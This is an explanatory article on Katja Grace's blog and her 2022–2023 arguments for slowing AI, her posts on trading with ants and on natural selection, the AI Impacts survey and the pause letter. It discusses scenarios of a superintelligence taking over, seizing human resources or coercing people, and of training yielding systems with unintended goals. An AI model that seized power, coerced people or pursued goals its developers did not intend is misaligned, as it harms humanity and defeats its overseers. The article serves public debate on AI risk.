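# World Spirit Sock Puppet in 2023: Katja Grace's blog during the debate over pausing AI

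## The blog and its case for slowing down AI

World Spirit Sock Puppet is the personal blog of Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Grace also co-founded AI Impacts, a research project that investigates how AI may develop and surveys AI researchers about it. In 2023 her writing was part of a public debate over whether companies and governments should slow AI development. Many of the people who began that debate worry about existential risk from AI, the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. For years most of them had worked on alignment, the technical problem of building AI systems whose goals are acceptable to people. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December 2022, Grace (2022) asked why so few of them had considered trying to delay or prevent the building of dangerous AI.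 Three months later, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and newspapers began covering the question.

### Grace and her blogs

Grace studied human ecology and science communication, according to her personal website, *Katja Grace*. By October 2022 she was lead researcher at AI Impacts, according to its staff page, *Katja Grace*. TIME magazine later put her on its list of influential people in AI, and she said in an interview for its profile, *Katja Grace* (2024), that she was good at paying attention to things that might matter but that people are tempted to ignore.

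Grace had blogged for years before World Spirit Sock Puppet. An older biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*, connects her with a blog named Meteuphoric and lists some of her titles, including "Free will isn't a concept (unless you mean determinism)" and "When is investment procrastination?". Another blog, Worldly Positions, ran on Tumblr. Readers without a Tumblr account had trouble browsing it, so Grace imported the archive into "world spirit sock stack", the Substack edition of her current blog. *Worldly Positions archive briefly with private drafts* recounts how Substack also published her unfinished drafts. She thought the worst were some abortive poems. The Substack edition's menu links to both older blogs.

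Most of the discussion of Grace's posts took place on other sites. She reposts to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and some essays also reach the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are interested in doing good by careful calculation. AI Impacts publishes some on its own blog. *We don't trade with ants* appeared there and on LessWrong on 10 January 2023. The LessWrong copy received 281 points and 110 comments, placing it among the fifty highest-scoring posts of that year. *How to eat potato chips while typing*, also from 2023, mentions that Grace had recently learned to drink from a can. One reader remarked on the high variance in the challenges she was tackling. Another thought it unlucky that she had solved the potato chip problem and not AI strategy. In 2024 and 2025 Grace continued to mix pieces on AI with posts about *Twin Peaks*, *Wicked* and the psychology of debt.

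### What the essay asked for

Someone who expects a machine to take over the world and kill everyone can try to build a safer machine first, or try to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. People around Grace had spent years trying to build the safer machine. They approved of not actively speeding AI up, and some planned to coordinate later, such as at deployment. But when the suggestion was to start actively slowing AI down now, and to call it that, they tended to say "of course not" and change the subject.

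Her essay opens with a mock conversation in which some people announce that AI might kill everyone, so they will design a godlike AI of perfect goodness. Others call this ambitious. The designers agree, but say they are very smart, so it could work. After a decade and a half they give up, and the others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead. The designers reply that this would mean coordinating numerous people, and that they may be arrogant but they "aren't delusional".

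Grace's position is milder than the satire. She thinks the first guess about slowing some AI research should be a strong "probably", and that the idea deserves a decent amount of thought before anyone discards it. She says she could go either way on whether any particular near-term effort is wise, but leans towards yes. She is firmest in criticising a double standard among people who respond to the enormous difficulty of alignment with enormous effort but treat the difficulty of coordination as a reason to stop. If they had taken that attitude to technical work, she writes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

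The comparison is strongest against people who think both projects are nearly hopeless but still pursue only alignment. It is weaker against someone who thinks alignment is going tolerably well, or whose skills suit technical research much better than politics.

Grace uses "slowing down" to mean any of several things. General progress might slow because funding fell. Researchers and money might move from riskier work, such as work on very large models, to other projects. Researchers might also halt a category of work until they were confident it was safe, which for some systems could mean permanently. She deliberately includes safety rules that cause delay only as a side effect.

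### Technologies people have held back

Grace thought many dismissals of slowing down AI rested on a belief that technology follows a fixed path, so that any attempt to leave out a step is both futile and extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a version of this idea the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

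Her first reply is that economic incentives don't push people to build machines nobody wants. Engineers could build a device that sprays excrement into its user's eyes, but presumably nobody has. An AI system that would very probably destroy the world when switched on is similar, because its makers would lose by building it too, although someone might still build it by mistake. The argument assumes that the builders know the danger, and Grace grants that they may be wrong about it, or may care more about a shot at scientific success than about later harm.

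So she turns to technologies with large apparent value. Her list runs to about ten entries:

- In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. People also died while covid vaccines went through their trials.
- In genetics, the first researchers to work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own experiments. Guidelines followed, in the process associated with the Asilomar Conference, and they prohibited some experiments outright. Genetically modified food and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, also met restraint.
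- Few scientists anywhere pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people. A researcher in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison for it.
- Nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and the development of recreational drugs all move more slowly than they could.
- Research on human subjects carries heavy ethical rules. For one harmless survey of her own, Grace estimated that compliance added perhaps more than half of the total effort.

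She includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons too, with the caveat that some of them may simply not be useful.

The human genetics case bears most directly on AI. Grace observes that such techniques could make a country more competitive, yet countries have held back without, as far as she knows, any explicit agreement. Other entries are weaker. Cost as well as caution may explain some of nuclear power's slow progress, and several states did build nuclear bombs. Grace presents the whole list as guesses about which technologies are valuable and have been delayed. She chose the cases because they were slow, so the list cannot show how often people try to restrain a technology and fail. It does refute the claim she had encountered, that people never restrain a valuable technology.

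Grace finds a different kind of evidence in the history of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. Grace infers from the eleven-year delay in pursuing such a valuable drug that economic forces are weaker than people assume and human choices matter more.

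### Ordinary means

Grace suspected that "slow down AI" made people think of terrorism or an implausible global agreement. Her alternatives are mostly mundane. A researcher or donor can decline to advance AI and ask others to do the same. Activists can negotiate with developers, pay them or criticise them publicly. Writers can produce fiction and opinion pieces, and engineers can build demonstrations of risk, so that public unease influences job choices, company policies and national laws. Researchers who think their work might kill everyone can organise to stop together, or agree in advance on precautions for defined situations, as the geneticists did.

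Some of Grace's proposals are more technical. Regulators and sellers could reduce the supply of computing power. Laboratories could publish less of what helps their rivals. Journals could verify a result and record who had it first, but withhold the details. Grace models this on the physicist Leo Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. She also suggests that people who can't do these things themselves talk to someone who can.

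Grace also points out that people can coordinate without a treaty. Almost nobody in the world eats sand, because nearly everyone knows it is a bad idea. People avoid wearing Victorian dress in the street, even if they find it prettier than modern clothes, because nobody else wears it. Norms about acceptable speech can persist when few people accept the reasons for them, as long as people who fail to enforce them are shamed too. If AI really is likely to kill the people who build it, she argues, good information could produce much of the coordination needed, and many places could adopt similar local regulations for similar reasons.

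But sand is an easy case, because nobody profits from eating a little of it, whereas each step towards a dangerous AI system may be useful and safe by itself. Competition between developers also complicates things, and Grace uses simple game models to answer the fear of an arms race.

### Objections she expected

The essay began as a collection of reasons against slowing down AI that people had given Grace over many months. The blogger Scott Alexander had summarised several of them, including the worry that campaigning for slower AI would mean "defecting" against AI researchers who were friends of the safety community. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that regulation would fail because everyone likes cures and jobs, and that the attempt would make AI researchers see safety people as enemies. Grace answers that the researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that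 many of them take the risk seriously, so caution is a way of cooperating with them. If safety people fear being punished for speaking up, she thinks they should say so rather than call it "defection", which puts commonsense morality on the wrong side. She adds that plenty of people outside the safety community have a stake in AI and have no friendship with the researchers to betray.

Another common objection was that enormous effort would delay AI by only a year or two. Yudkowsky had written that if the careful laboratories stood back, Facebook's would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace thinks a year matters a good deal. It contains eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them needs to go into something useful. Alliances shift, and public opinion can turn within weeks, as it did over covid in February 2020. She also suspects that people tend to treat every force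 as either zero or infinite, and so dismiss a regulation as worthless if it misses one dangerous project.

Grace responds to the worry that ignorant officials would write bad rules by saying that bad rules slow AI down perfectly well. This is true if the goal is delay, but it doesn't help anyone who wants officials to stop only the dangerous projects.

Her evidence on persuasion is thin, and she calls herself "pretty non-confident" about it. She reports easy conversations about AI risk with strangers, including a makeup artist and a driver in Santiago who had a book on the subject open on his front seat. But a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum said friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

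### The overhang, and one name for many measures

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom Grace thanks for discussion in the essay, raised a difficulty that her replies do not resolve. He argued that delay can build an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and know-how that allows a sudden jump later. If a government caps the size of AI training runs for ten years, chips will still get cheaper and researchers will still find more efficient methods. When the cap lifts, or when somebody evades it, a developer can jump to a far more powerful system without the intermediate models that would have given warning, and a misaligned system could take over more easily. Shah also expected slowing measures to fall hardest on careful companies. A public campaign might produce limits on firms that openly pursue human-level AI and employ safety teams, but not on firms that dismiss such talk and say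 they are only building powerful tools.

Grace does discuss some related arguments for speed. Using each advance as soon as it is possible may keep progress smooth, so that nobody gets far ahead and people understand what they are dealing with. If developers can delay only for a limited time, they may do better to delay late, when safety researchers have more advanced systems to study. And if spending on hardware grows at its own pace, pushing forward now may slow progress later, leaving more time in the informative period before AI becomes dangerous. She finds all of these arguments plausible, knows of no decisive analysis, and does not pursue them further.

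The size of the overhang depends on the measure. A cap on training runs lets chips and methods accumulate, while a limit on chip production, which is on Grace's list, slows that accumulation, as does a fall in research funding. Her broad definition becomes a problem here because it groups together measures as different as a drop in investment, a move of researchers to safer projects and a ban on one class of system. These have different drawbacks, affect different people and leave different overhangs. The broad definition suits her purpose, since she is arguing against a blanket dismissal and a single promising measure would be enough to refute it. But a reader she convinces still has no way to choose among the measures.

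### How people acted on it

A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, later wrote that the essay's influence was hard to judge but guessed that it was "very" influential. The reviewer recalled that around the time the essay appeared, many people changed strategy and slowing AI became a much more common goal. The reviewer was close to events and had read an early draft, so the recollection is good evidence about that circle, but it cannot separate the essay's effect from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks before the essay. Coverage also spread beyond the forums. *Media*, the press page on Grace's website, lists a 2023 Vox article by Sigal Samuel titled "The case for slowing down AI".

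The reviewer agreed with most of Grace's arguments but disliked much of what followed. The reviewer argued that technology has driven humanity's success, which should create a very strong presumption against stopping almost any of it. Yet the complaints that won support for slowing AI were often about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or the decline of traditional romance, and anyone who accepts those as grounds for a halt would also have to oppose a lot of harmless technology. The reviewer was drawn to an alliance with people who had such complaints and thought it was probably a good idea, but worried that allies start to blur their beliefs together. Grace had counted on diffuse public dislike as a useful force, noting that opposition to genetic engineering impeded it without anyone understanding the details, and the review describes the drawbacks of relying on that force. The reviewer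 still ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022.

### The argument again in 2026

Grace returned to the subject in *We can prevent progress!* (2026), a short post aimed at people who say that nobody can prevent progress. She argues that they conflate an increase in technological information and tools with things getting better. The dispute is about whether more AI would make things better, so calling it "progress" assumes the answer.

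Once she separates the two ideas, the slogan looks false for both. People have been able to stop things from getting better since at least the time of the Sea Peoples, the raiders she associates with the collapse of Bronze Age societies. On slowing technology, she asks whether anyone believes that the FDA does not slow the pharmaceutical industry. Perhaps people are so used to the pace of drug development that they no longer see it as slow, or perhaps they think the delay does not count because it is a side effect of pursuing safety. In the second case, she replies, the same arrangement would do for AI. She repeats most of her 2022 list and also asks why funding, input costs and regulation could not slow a technology down if they can speed it up.

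One commenter on Grace's post replied that slowing AI is valuable only if safety research does not slow with it, and expected US regulation to hurt safety research at least as much as AI capabilities. The condition is stricter than necessary. If a rule halved the pace of capabilities and cut the pace of safety work by a quarter, researchers would still finish 50% more safety work before AI reached any given level of capability than they would without the rule. The commenter's prediction about regulation matters more, because a rule that hurt safety work more than capabilities would leave everyone worse off.

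Another reader accepted the historical cases but denied that AI resembles them. This reader wrote that extinction risk from AI has little political weight, no scientific consensus behind it and no concrete disaster to point to, that stopping superintelligence would also have massive economic costs and require fast worldwide coordination, and that no case on Grace's list combined all of these. A third participant replied that the list has many examples of the economic and coordination problems, and that the rest amounts to saying the safety argument cannot win because it has not won yet. The reply is stronger on political weight, which can change, than on speed. The recombinant DNA moratorium involved a small scientific community, and countries converged on restraint in human genetics without a rival technology improving every few months.

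## Short posts on ants and natural selection

In January 2023 Grace published two short posts about examples from nature that people usually offer as reasons to fear AI. One is that humans don't trade with ants, and the other is that humans have abandoned the goal natural selection shaped them to pursue. Grace takes the danger from AI seriously, but in these posts she checks whether the examples are true of ants and of human evolution before asking what they imply about AI.

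She treats small domestic questions the same way. *How to eat potato chips while typing*, posted on 3 January, is about greasy fingers on a keyboard. Her usual method was to eat a lot while acting as though she were about to type, wash her hands, type for a while and start again, which largely defeated the purpose. She had often vaguely imagined that chopsticks would help, and also that they wouldn't. When she tried them, they worked on potato chips and popcorn. She says a knife and fork would be worse because they are bad at hard, crunchy food and because reaching to the side with both hands is more awkward than reaching with one. A commenter replied that a fork works if you slide it in from the side and catch the chip between two prongs.

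### What ants could do for people

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) takes its title from a retort to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them. Grace thinks the retort depends on the reasoning that humans are so much bigger, cleverer and more powerful than ants that ants have nothing humans need, and that if they did, humans could just take it. On this reasoning, an AI far above humans would presumably be in the same position towards them.

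Grace thinks both parts of this are wrong. Trade usually creates value, because each party can do something that the other wants. People who find the argument convincing instead picture trade as a swap of objects with fixed values, in which case a strong party does at least as well by robbing a weak one. Someone who kills ants and robs their nest gets dirt and a little food, but loses the work the ants could do, which is the valuable thing about them.

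An appendix to the post lists about twenty jobs. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers. They could look for smoke inside a wall, carry glue to a crack, detect explosives by scent, or tunnel under a garden so that people can lay a pipe without digging up the lawn. They could also leave people's houses, which would save residents the effort of killing them. Farmers have used ants against pests since about 400 AD.

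Grace then estimates whether the work would cover the wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if the ants accept sugar. Foraging ants usually collect more than they eat, to support others in the colony, so she raises the wage to $5 to compete with foraging. She bases their output on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony spends three weeks on a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. A day's crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 grams. So a colony could clean the cafeteria for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States, so $5 buys less than nine minutes of it.

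The numbers are rough, and two of them fit together badly. A million ants that eat 2 kilograms a day should not need three weeks to eat 1.5 kilograms of meat. That is about 70 grams a day, enough for only 35,000 ants at Grace's rate of consumption, so the colony on the carcass either is much smaller than a million or gets most of its food elsewhere. The mismatch helps her case, since a full million could presumably carry more. More seriously, Grace leaves out the cost of managing the ants. Somebody would have to get them to arrive after closing time, pick up crumbs without getting into the kitchen, and go home.

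Grace thinks trade with ants fails because people can't tell ants what they want done or get them to recognise that payment would follow. She allows that language may not be the only obstacle. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and stable identity that would let an ant keep a commitment it made five minutes ago. But if people could convey even a very simple deal, such as a plate of honey in the garden once every ant had left the house, both sides would gain.

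AI systems can communicate with people, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not prevent trade between AI and humans. Grace considers the objection that a far superior AI would find human concepts hopelessly poor. She answers that useful bargains don't need many concepts, and that telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would accomplish a lot.

Some readers thought she had attributed too much to communication. One pointed out that ants have the bodies but not the minds for most of the jobs on her list, and can't organise themselves for tasks much different from those they evolved to do. Another observed that people already know something about what drives ants, and mostly use it to trick them into eating poison. If the obstacle is ants' lack of flexible thought, the contrast with AI is weaker, because people might also lack the kind of thought that an advanced system needs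 in a partner.

Grace notes that people may end up worse placed than ants in one respect. Ants can do many things that people can't, but at some point, arguably, people will have no such abilities to offer AI, and then they "will be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us". She adds that this need not happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, so people may keep some niche uses for a while. She also wonders whether AI will trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to the ants.

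### Replacement and coercion

Once Grace has made this concession, trade depends on whether AI could get the same work done with fewer resources. One LessWrong commenter set out four conditions for trade with an ant colony. People must be able to communicate with it with little effort, it must keep its bargains, there must be useful tasks that it does reliably, and people must be unable to build anything that does those tasks with fewer resources. The last condition also covers engineered ants that eat less and accept a smaller share. The commenter expected that condition to fail between people and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the commenter's example, such an AI would not pay people to pedal generator bikes, even if they spoke its language and never wandered off, because bikes generate electricity inefficiently.

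In Grace's cafeteria example, ants at $5 a day look cheap because the alternative is a person at $35 an hour. If a shop sold a robot that cleaned the floor for $1 a day, nobody would hire the ants, even if they spoke perfect English. The ants couldn't match that price, because they need $3 worth of sugar a day to stay alive.

Replying to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 January, Rob Bensinger applied this reasoning to people. He wrote that human arms can carry things and human brains can solve problems, but that humans are the best possible infrastructure for only an extremely narrow range of goals. In his view, an AI that kept people only for their labour would inevitably phase them out. He also doubted that AI would ever be strong enough to take control but too weak to gain by replacing people. Another reader objected that AI currently can't do anything without people, and that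 nobody had explained how it would end this dependence.

Grace and Bensinger disagree mainly about timing. She thinks there may be a period when AI is very powerful and people are still useful to it, and he expects no such period. A LessWrong commenter suggested that one could arise if an AI's exceptional skill in one field let it defeat humanity before it could cheaply replace most human labour. While AI was still weak, people might also help it in exchange for a promise of a tiny share of the universe later. But the AI would have to keep that promise after it no longer needed them, and people who could verify such a promise might as well use the same ability to build a safe AI.

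Being useful doesn't guarantee payment, either. People communicate fairly well with dogs, and dogs do useful work, but people own them and breed them for obedience. One commenter observed that Lassie gets a biscuit however many millions her trainer earns. Beekeepers use smoke to manage their bees, take the honey and leave corn syrup in its place. On the other side, a reader of Grace's post cited monkeys in Bali that steal tourists' belongings and return them for snacks, and argued that an exploitative exchange is still a trade. Perhaps it is, but people who hope that AI will trade with them presumably want to be treated better than farmed bees.

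Other readers brought up slavery, which exposes a gap in Grace's argument. Slaves could talk, and their owners forced them to do valuable work. Grace shows that robbing a creature doesn't get you its labour. Threatening it can get you its labour, and threats require communication just as bargains do. Her own example of a minimal deal, in which the ants move or die, is a threat. Removing the language barrier therefore makes both trade and coercion easier.

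### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Some people hope that humans and AI would still trade after AI had surpassed humans at everything. They appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at every task. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook four meals. The AI gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report. If they trade at half a report per meal, the person can cook for an hour and receive two reports instead of writing one. The AI gets four meals for two reports instead of giving up four reports to cook them itself.

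The calculation compares trade with leaving each other alone, and leaves out the possibility that the AI takes the person's kitchen. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that the theory predicts mutual benefit only under certain conditions, which dealings with a superintelligence probably wouldn't meet. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that Ricardo's principle did not protect horses from slaughter once people had cars. He adds that peaceful trade with Native Americans would not always have made Europeans richer than taking their land, because the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land.

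The remark comes from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which Yudkowsky wrote and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reposted on its website. Earth blocks about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he is rich. On whether people could trade for the sunlight, the discussion of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* includes the reply that even if people could produce more with it than the AI could, the AI could probably force them to do so.

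*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* imagines an AI that values cat videos and could make 500 of them with the energy that a person uses to make one. Because the AI is so much more efficient, it would gain enough from seizing the person's energy that it might try even at very poor odds. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people if they are already protected against seizure, but it doesn't provide that protection.

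Even people with secure property might not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts that people would still have tasks to do in an economy full of superior artificial general intelligence (AGI), but argues that this isn't enough for them to flourish, because the market price of their labour could be too low. Grace's ants earn a living wage because they are cheap to feed and the human alternative is expensive. If a machine can do a person's daily work for ten cents, an employer who cares only about the result has no reason to pay the person more than that.

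*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise, trade with it and become more productive, and are unlikely to be replaced as horses were. It concedes that higher wages are not guaranteed, and part of its case is that humans will own the AIs and spend the gains on things other humans can produce. Grace's post, by contrast, concerns the risk that AI takes power for itself. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* thought the trade argument applies to narrow AI tools, but not to general AI that can do whole jobs for much less than any human would charge.

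These objections do not refute Grace's point about ants, but they give little support to the hope that AI will trade with people. The LessWrong reader who announced that the site had selected her post as worth reading reacted similarly. This reader appreciated the fresh look at a common argument, but still disagreed with the post's thrust and did not find the prospects reassuring.

### Have humans abandoned natural selection?

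Grace posted *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* to LessWrong on 12 January, two days after the post on ants. It concerns a standard warning about AI training. Natural selection favours genes that increase inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. But humans evolved hungers, fears, loves and lusts that led to children in prehistoric conditions, rather than a deep loyalty to genetic fitness. People today could use their wealth to raise families of fifty, but prefer pampered dogs and nice sitting rooms. Developers who make many random systems and destroy those that don't do what they want may likewise get a system that does what they want only while circumstances stay the same.

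Grace had heard acquaintances dispute this, and it struck her that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection". She argues that selection in the broadest sense favours anything that tends to exist, including ideas that stay in people's minds, tools that people can copy and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By that standard, humanity's success depends on how long it, or some important part of it, lasts. She thinks humans could plausibly spread to other stars and galaxies, which would be remarkable for creatures with urges that suited 200,000 BC. She grants that there is a large chance they will wreck everything first, and that a species single-mindedly interested in its own survival would probably do better.

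Grace's ants post tested a claim about ants against the facts, but her natural selection post changes the claim it discusses, from a warning about genes to one about existence. The writer gwern objected that this was group selectionism under another name, the idea that traits evolve because they help a group survive. Selection depends on relative fitness, so it can favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction, as long as their share of the group is growing. For example, a herd might have 50 cautious grazers and 50 greedy ones that are ruining the pasture. If each cautious animal leaves 0.5 offspring on average and each greedy one leaves 0.8, the next generation has 25 cautious animals and 40 greedy ones. The herd shrinks from 100 to 65, but the greedy share rises from 50% to about 62%.

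To support the objection, gwern cited the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is an individual's number of offspring, Cov is the covariance (how far the two rise and fall together) and a bar marks an average. If a drought halves everyone's offspring, the top and bottom of the fraction both halve and the result stays the same. Nothing in the equation rewards a population for continuing to exist. Relative fitness does tend to keep populations going, gwern allowed, but only somewhat. Grace could reply that extinct species are gone, which is a kind of selection too. But humans have only survived so far, and that doesn't show that selection shaped them to last for billions of years.

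Another commenter was not surprised that humans want to survive and colonise the galaxy, because both are useful for almost any goal. Someone who wants to compose music or get rich needs to be alive, and more resources help. A species with almost any set of desires would look well aligned with "existence", so its success would be very little evidence of whether training instils the goal a developer intends. The commenter would be much more optimistic about AI if developers only needed it to pursue something it had reason to pursue anyway. By Grace's broad standard, an AI that killed everyone and spread across the galaxy would be a great success. A different reader wrote that her argument supports the prediction that AI will be very good at surviving, but not that it will do what people tried to train it to do.

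Her standard may also be too easy to meet. One reader distinguished humanity as a whole from individual humans. Humanity is an evolving population, so calling it aligned with natural selection is almost trivial. Most individuals have some desire to make things that last, but it is one desire among many and often a means to status. The same reader noted that a universe where all activity has run down is also very persistent, so on a broad enough reading almost any process is aligned with selection.

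Another objection applies to both the original warning and Grace's reply. Throughout animal evolution, selection has favored only genes made of DNA. If people someday replace their DNA with another technology, they will have failed if the goal was to spread DNA, but succeeded if it was to spread genes of any material. The historical record fits both goals, and evolution had no intention that could settle which was right. AI developers do have intentions, but a system's training record can likewise fit both the goal they meant and one they didn't.

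## Expert surveys, open letters and the call for a pause

Grace examined arguments about AI in her posts on ants and evolution. At AI Impacts, she also surveyed AI researchers about how they expected the technology to turn out. In her 2022 survey, nearly half of the respondents gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. People cited that figure throughout the 2023 debate over a pause, often inaccurately.

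### The 2022 survey

Between June and August 2022, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies, some partial, a 17% response rate.

The best-known question concerns the long-run effect on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it will exist someday and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

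The median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% chance, and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it zero, while 48% gave it at least 10%. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) charted everyone's answers side by side. The change from 2016 she noticed most was a "big black bar of doom" at the pessimistic end.

AI Impacts also put more direct questions to smaller groups. Asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, the median respondent said 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this happens because people can't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that the mismatch was due either to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to the common tendency to find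 a detailed story more believable than a vague one.

### The letter asking for six months

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Other AI research could continue. The letter ended with the argument that society had paused other dangerous technologies and could do so again.

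Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that Bengio, the AI researcher who founded the Quebec institute, had signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute also advertised the support of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Grace also signed the letter, and explained why in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She argued that once such a letter exists, people deciding whether to sign should consider whether they want it to have more support. Someone drafting one, by contrast, might worry that it would get little attention and make a pause look hopeless. She thought that even if the letter failed, wide attention would help the next attempt.

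The criticism that stood out to her was that a pause might shrink the leading companies' advantage. Suppose one company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. During a six-month pause, it can't train anything stronger than GPT-4, while the rival, still below that limit, keeps catching up. Afterwards the leader is only three months ahead, so it can no longer spend half a year testing a dangerous model and still release it first. The race after the pause may therefore be faster, and the total delay small.

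Grace partly agreed. If the only options were a six-month pause and no pause, she said, it might be better to let one company get further ahead and perhaps stop near the end. But she thought both options were pretty bad and that people should aim for a substantial pause. She expected a short pause to make a long one pretty likely, and said that never trying for a long pause, for fear of getting only a short one, "seems doomy".

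The disagreement therefore depends on how much a short pause raises the chance of a long one. If a long pause would do ten times as much good as the lost margin does harm, a short pause is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than ten percentage points. Grace did not estimate the effect, but she gave reasons to expect one. A first pause would provide practice and show doubters that pausing is possible. She also guessed that it is much easier to slow a technology before particular people stand to make "piles of money next year".

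One of the hosts asked whether quieter persuasion might work better, such as suggesting to individual people at the laboratories that they slow down a little. Grace replied that people who want something very far from the default outcome should ask for it, or for something close to it, especially when time is short. If people only ask for what already sounds reasonable, more ambitious requests may never come to sound reasonable.

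### Critics of a pause

The hosts also raised the worry that a pause in 2023 would be premature. If campaigners slowed AI down and nothing terrible happened for a few years, people might not listen the next time. On this view, campaigners have a fixed amount of social capital and should save it for a more dangerous moment.

Grace thought spending social capital was more like making a bet, because if it goes well you end up with more than you started with. She expected to win this one, since AI would probably keep looking scary and people want much more from it than not being killed. For instance, they want to know why a system made a decision about their lives, and she considered such explanations totally out of the question at the time. Her answer is good on public mood, but you can also lose a bet, and someone who expects a better-informed case for a pause in two years has a reason to wait.

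A pause on such a lucrative technology could also be impossible to enforce. Grace replied with a case from her essay, the recombinant DNA moratorium. Some researchers were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that spreads between people, until somebody pointed out that this might cause a global disaster. As Grace recalled it, one scientist compared research to walking into a jungle where a tiger might eat you, and thought scientists had to go anyway. The researchers paused despite such opposition. She conceded that it was unclear how dangerous the experiments had been. The case shows that scientists can stop one another, but it offers no method for checking on companies with large budgets and private computers.

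Other critics regarded talk of extinction as a distraction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. The article's examples of present harms are discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Van Erven was criticising Grace's later survey, but his complaint also applies to the letter, since a halt on models beyond GPT-4 would do nothing about harms from systems already in use. Grace told the magazine that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

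The laboratories did not pause. Anthropic released Claude 2 that summer, and companies have since trained many systems far more powerful than GPT-4. By autumn, the United States, Britain and the European Union were working on AI rules, but much else had happened by then, and the letter's contribution is unknown. Grace had hoped that even a failed letter would attract attention, and this one did. The response made her more confident that many people easily see the danger, although she found it hard to observe opinion outside her own circles.

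### The extinction statement and the survey in the press

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives' signatures are evidence that concern about extinction had become respectable, but not that the executives wanted a pause, because the statement proposed no measures and set no deadline.

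Grace cited the statement alongside her own survey in her article for TIME. She wrote that nearly half of "more than 550" researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence, if built, would have an extremely bad impact. The number is lower than the survey's total of 738 respondents because 559 of them answered that question.

A popular but less careful version of the finding was that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% risk that AI will kill everyone. This version replaces "extremely bad" outcomes with extinction, omits the assumption that the machines exist, and includes researchers who never replied. Sundin objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the extinction question had a response rate of only 4%.

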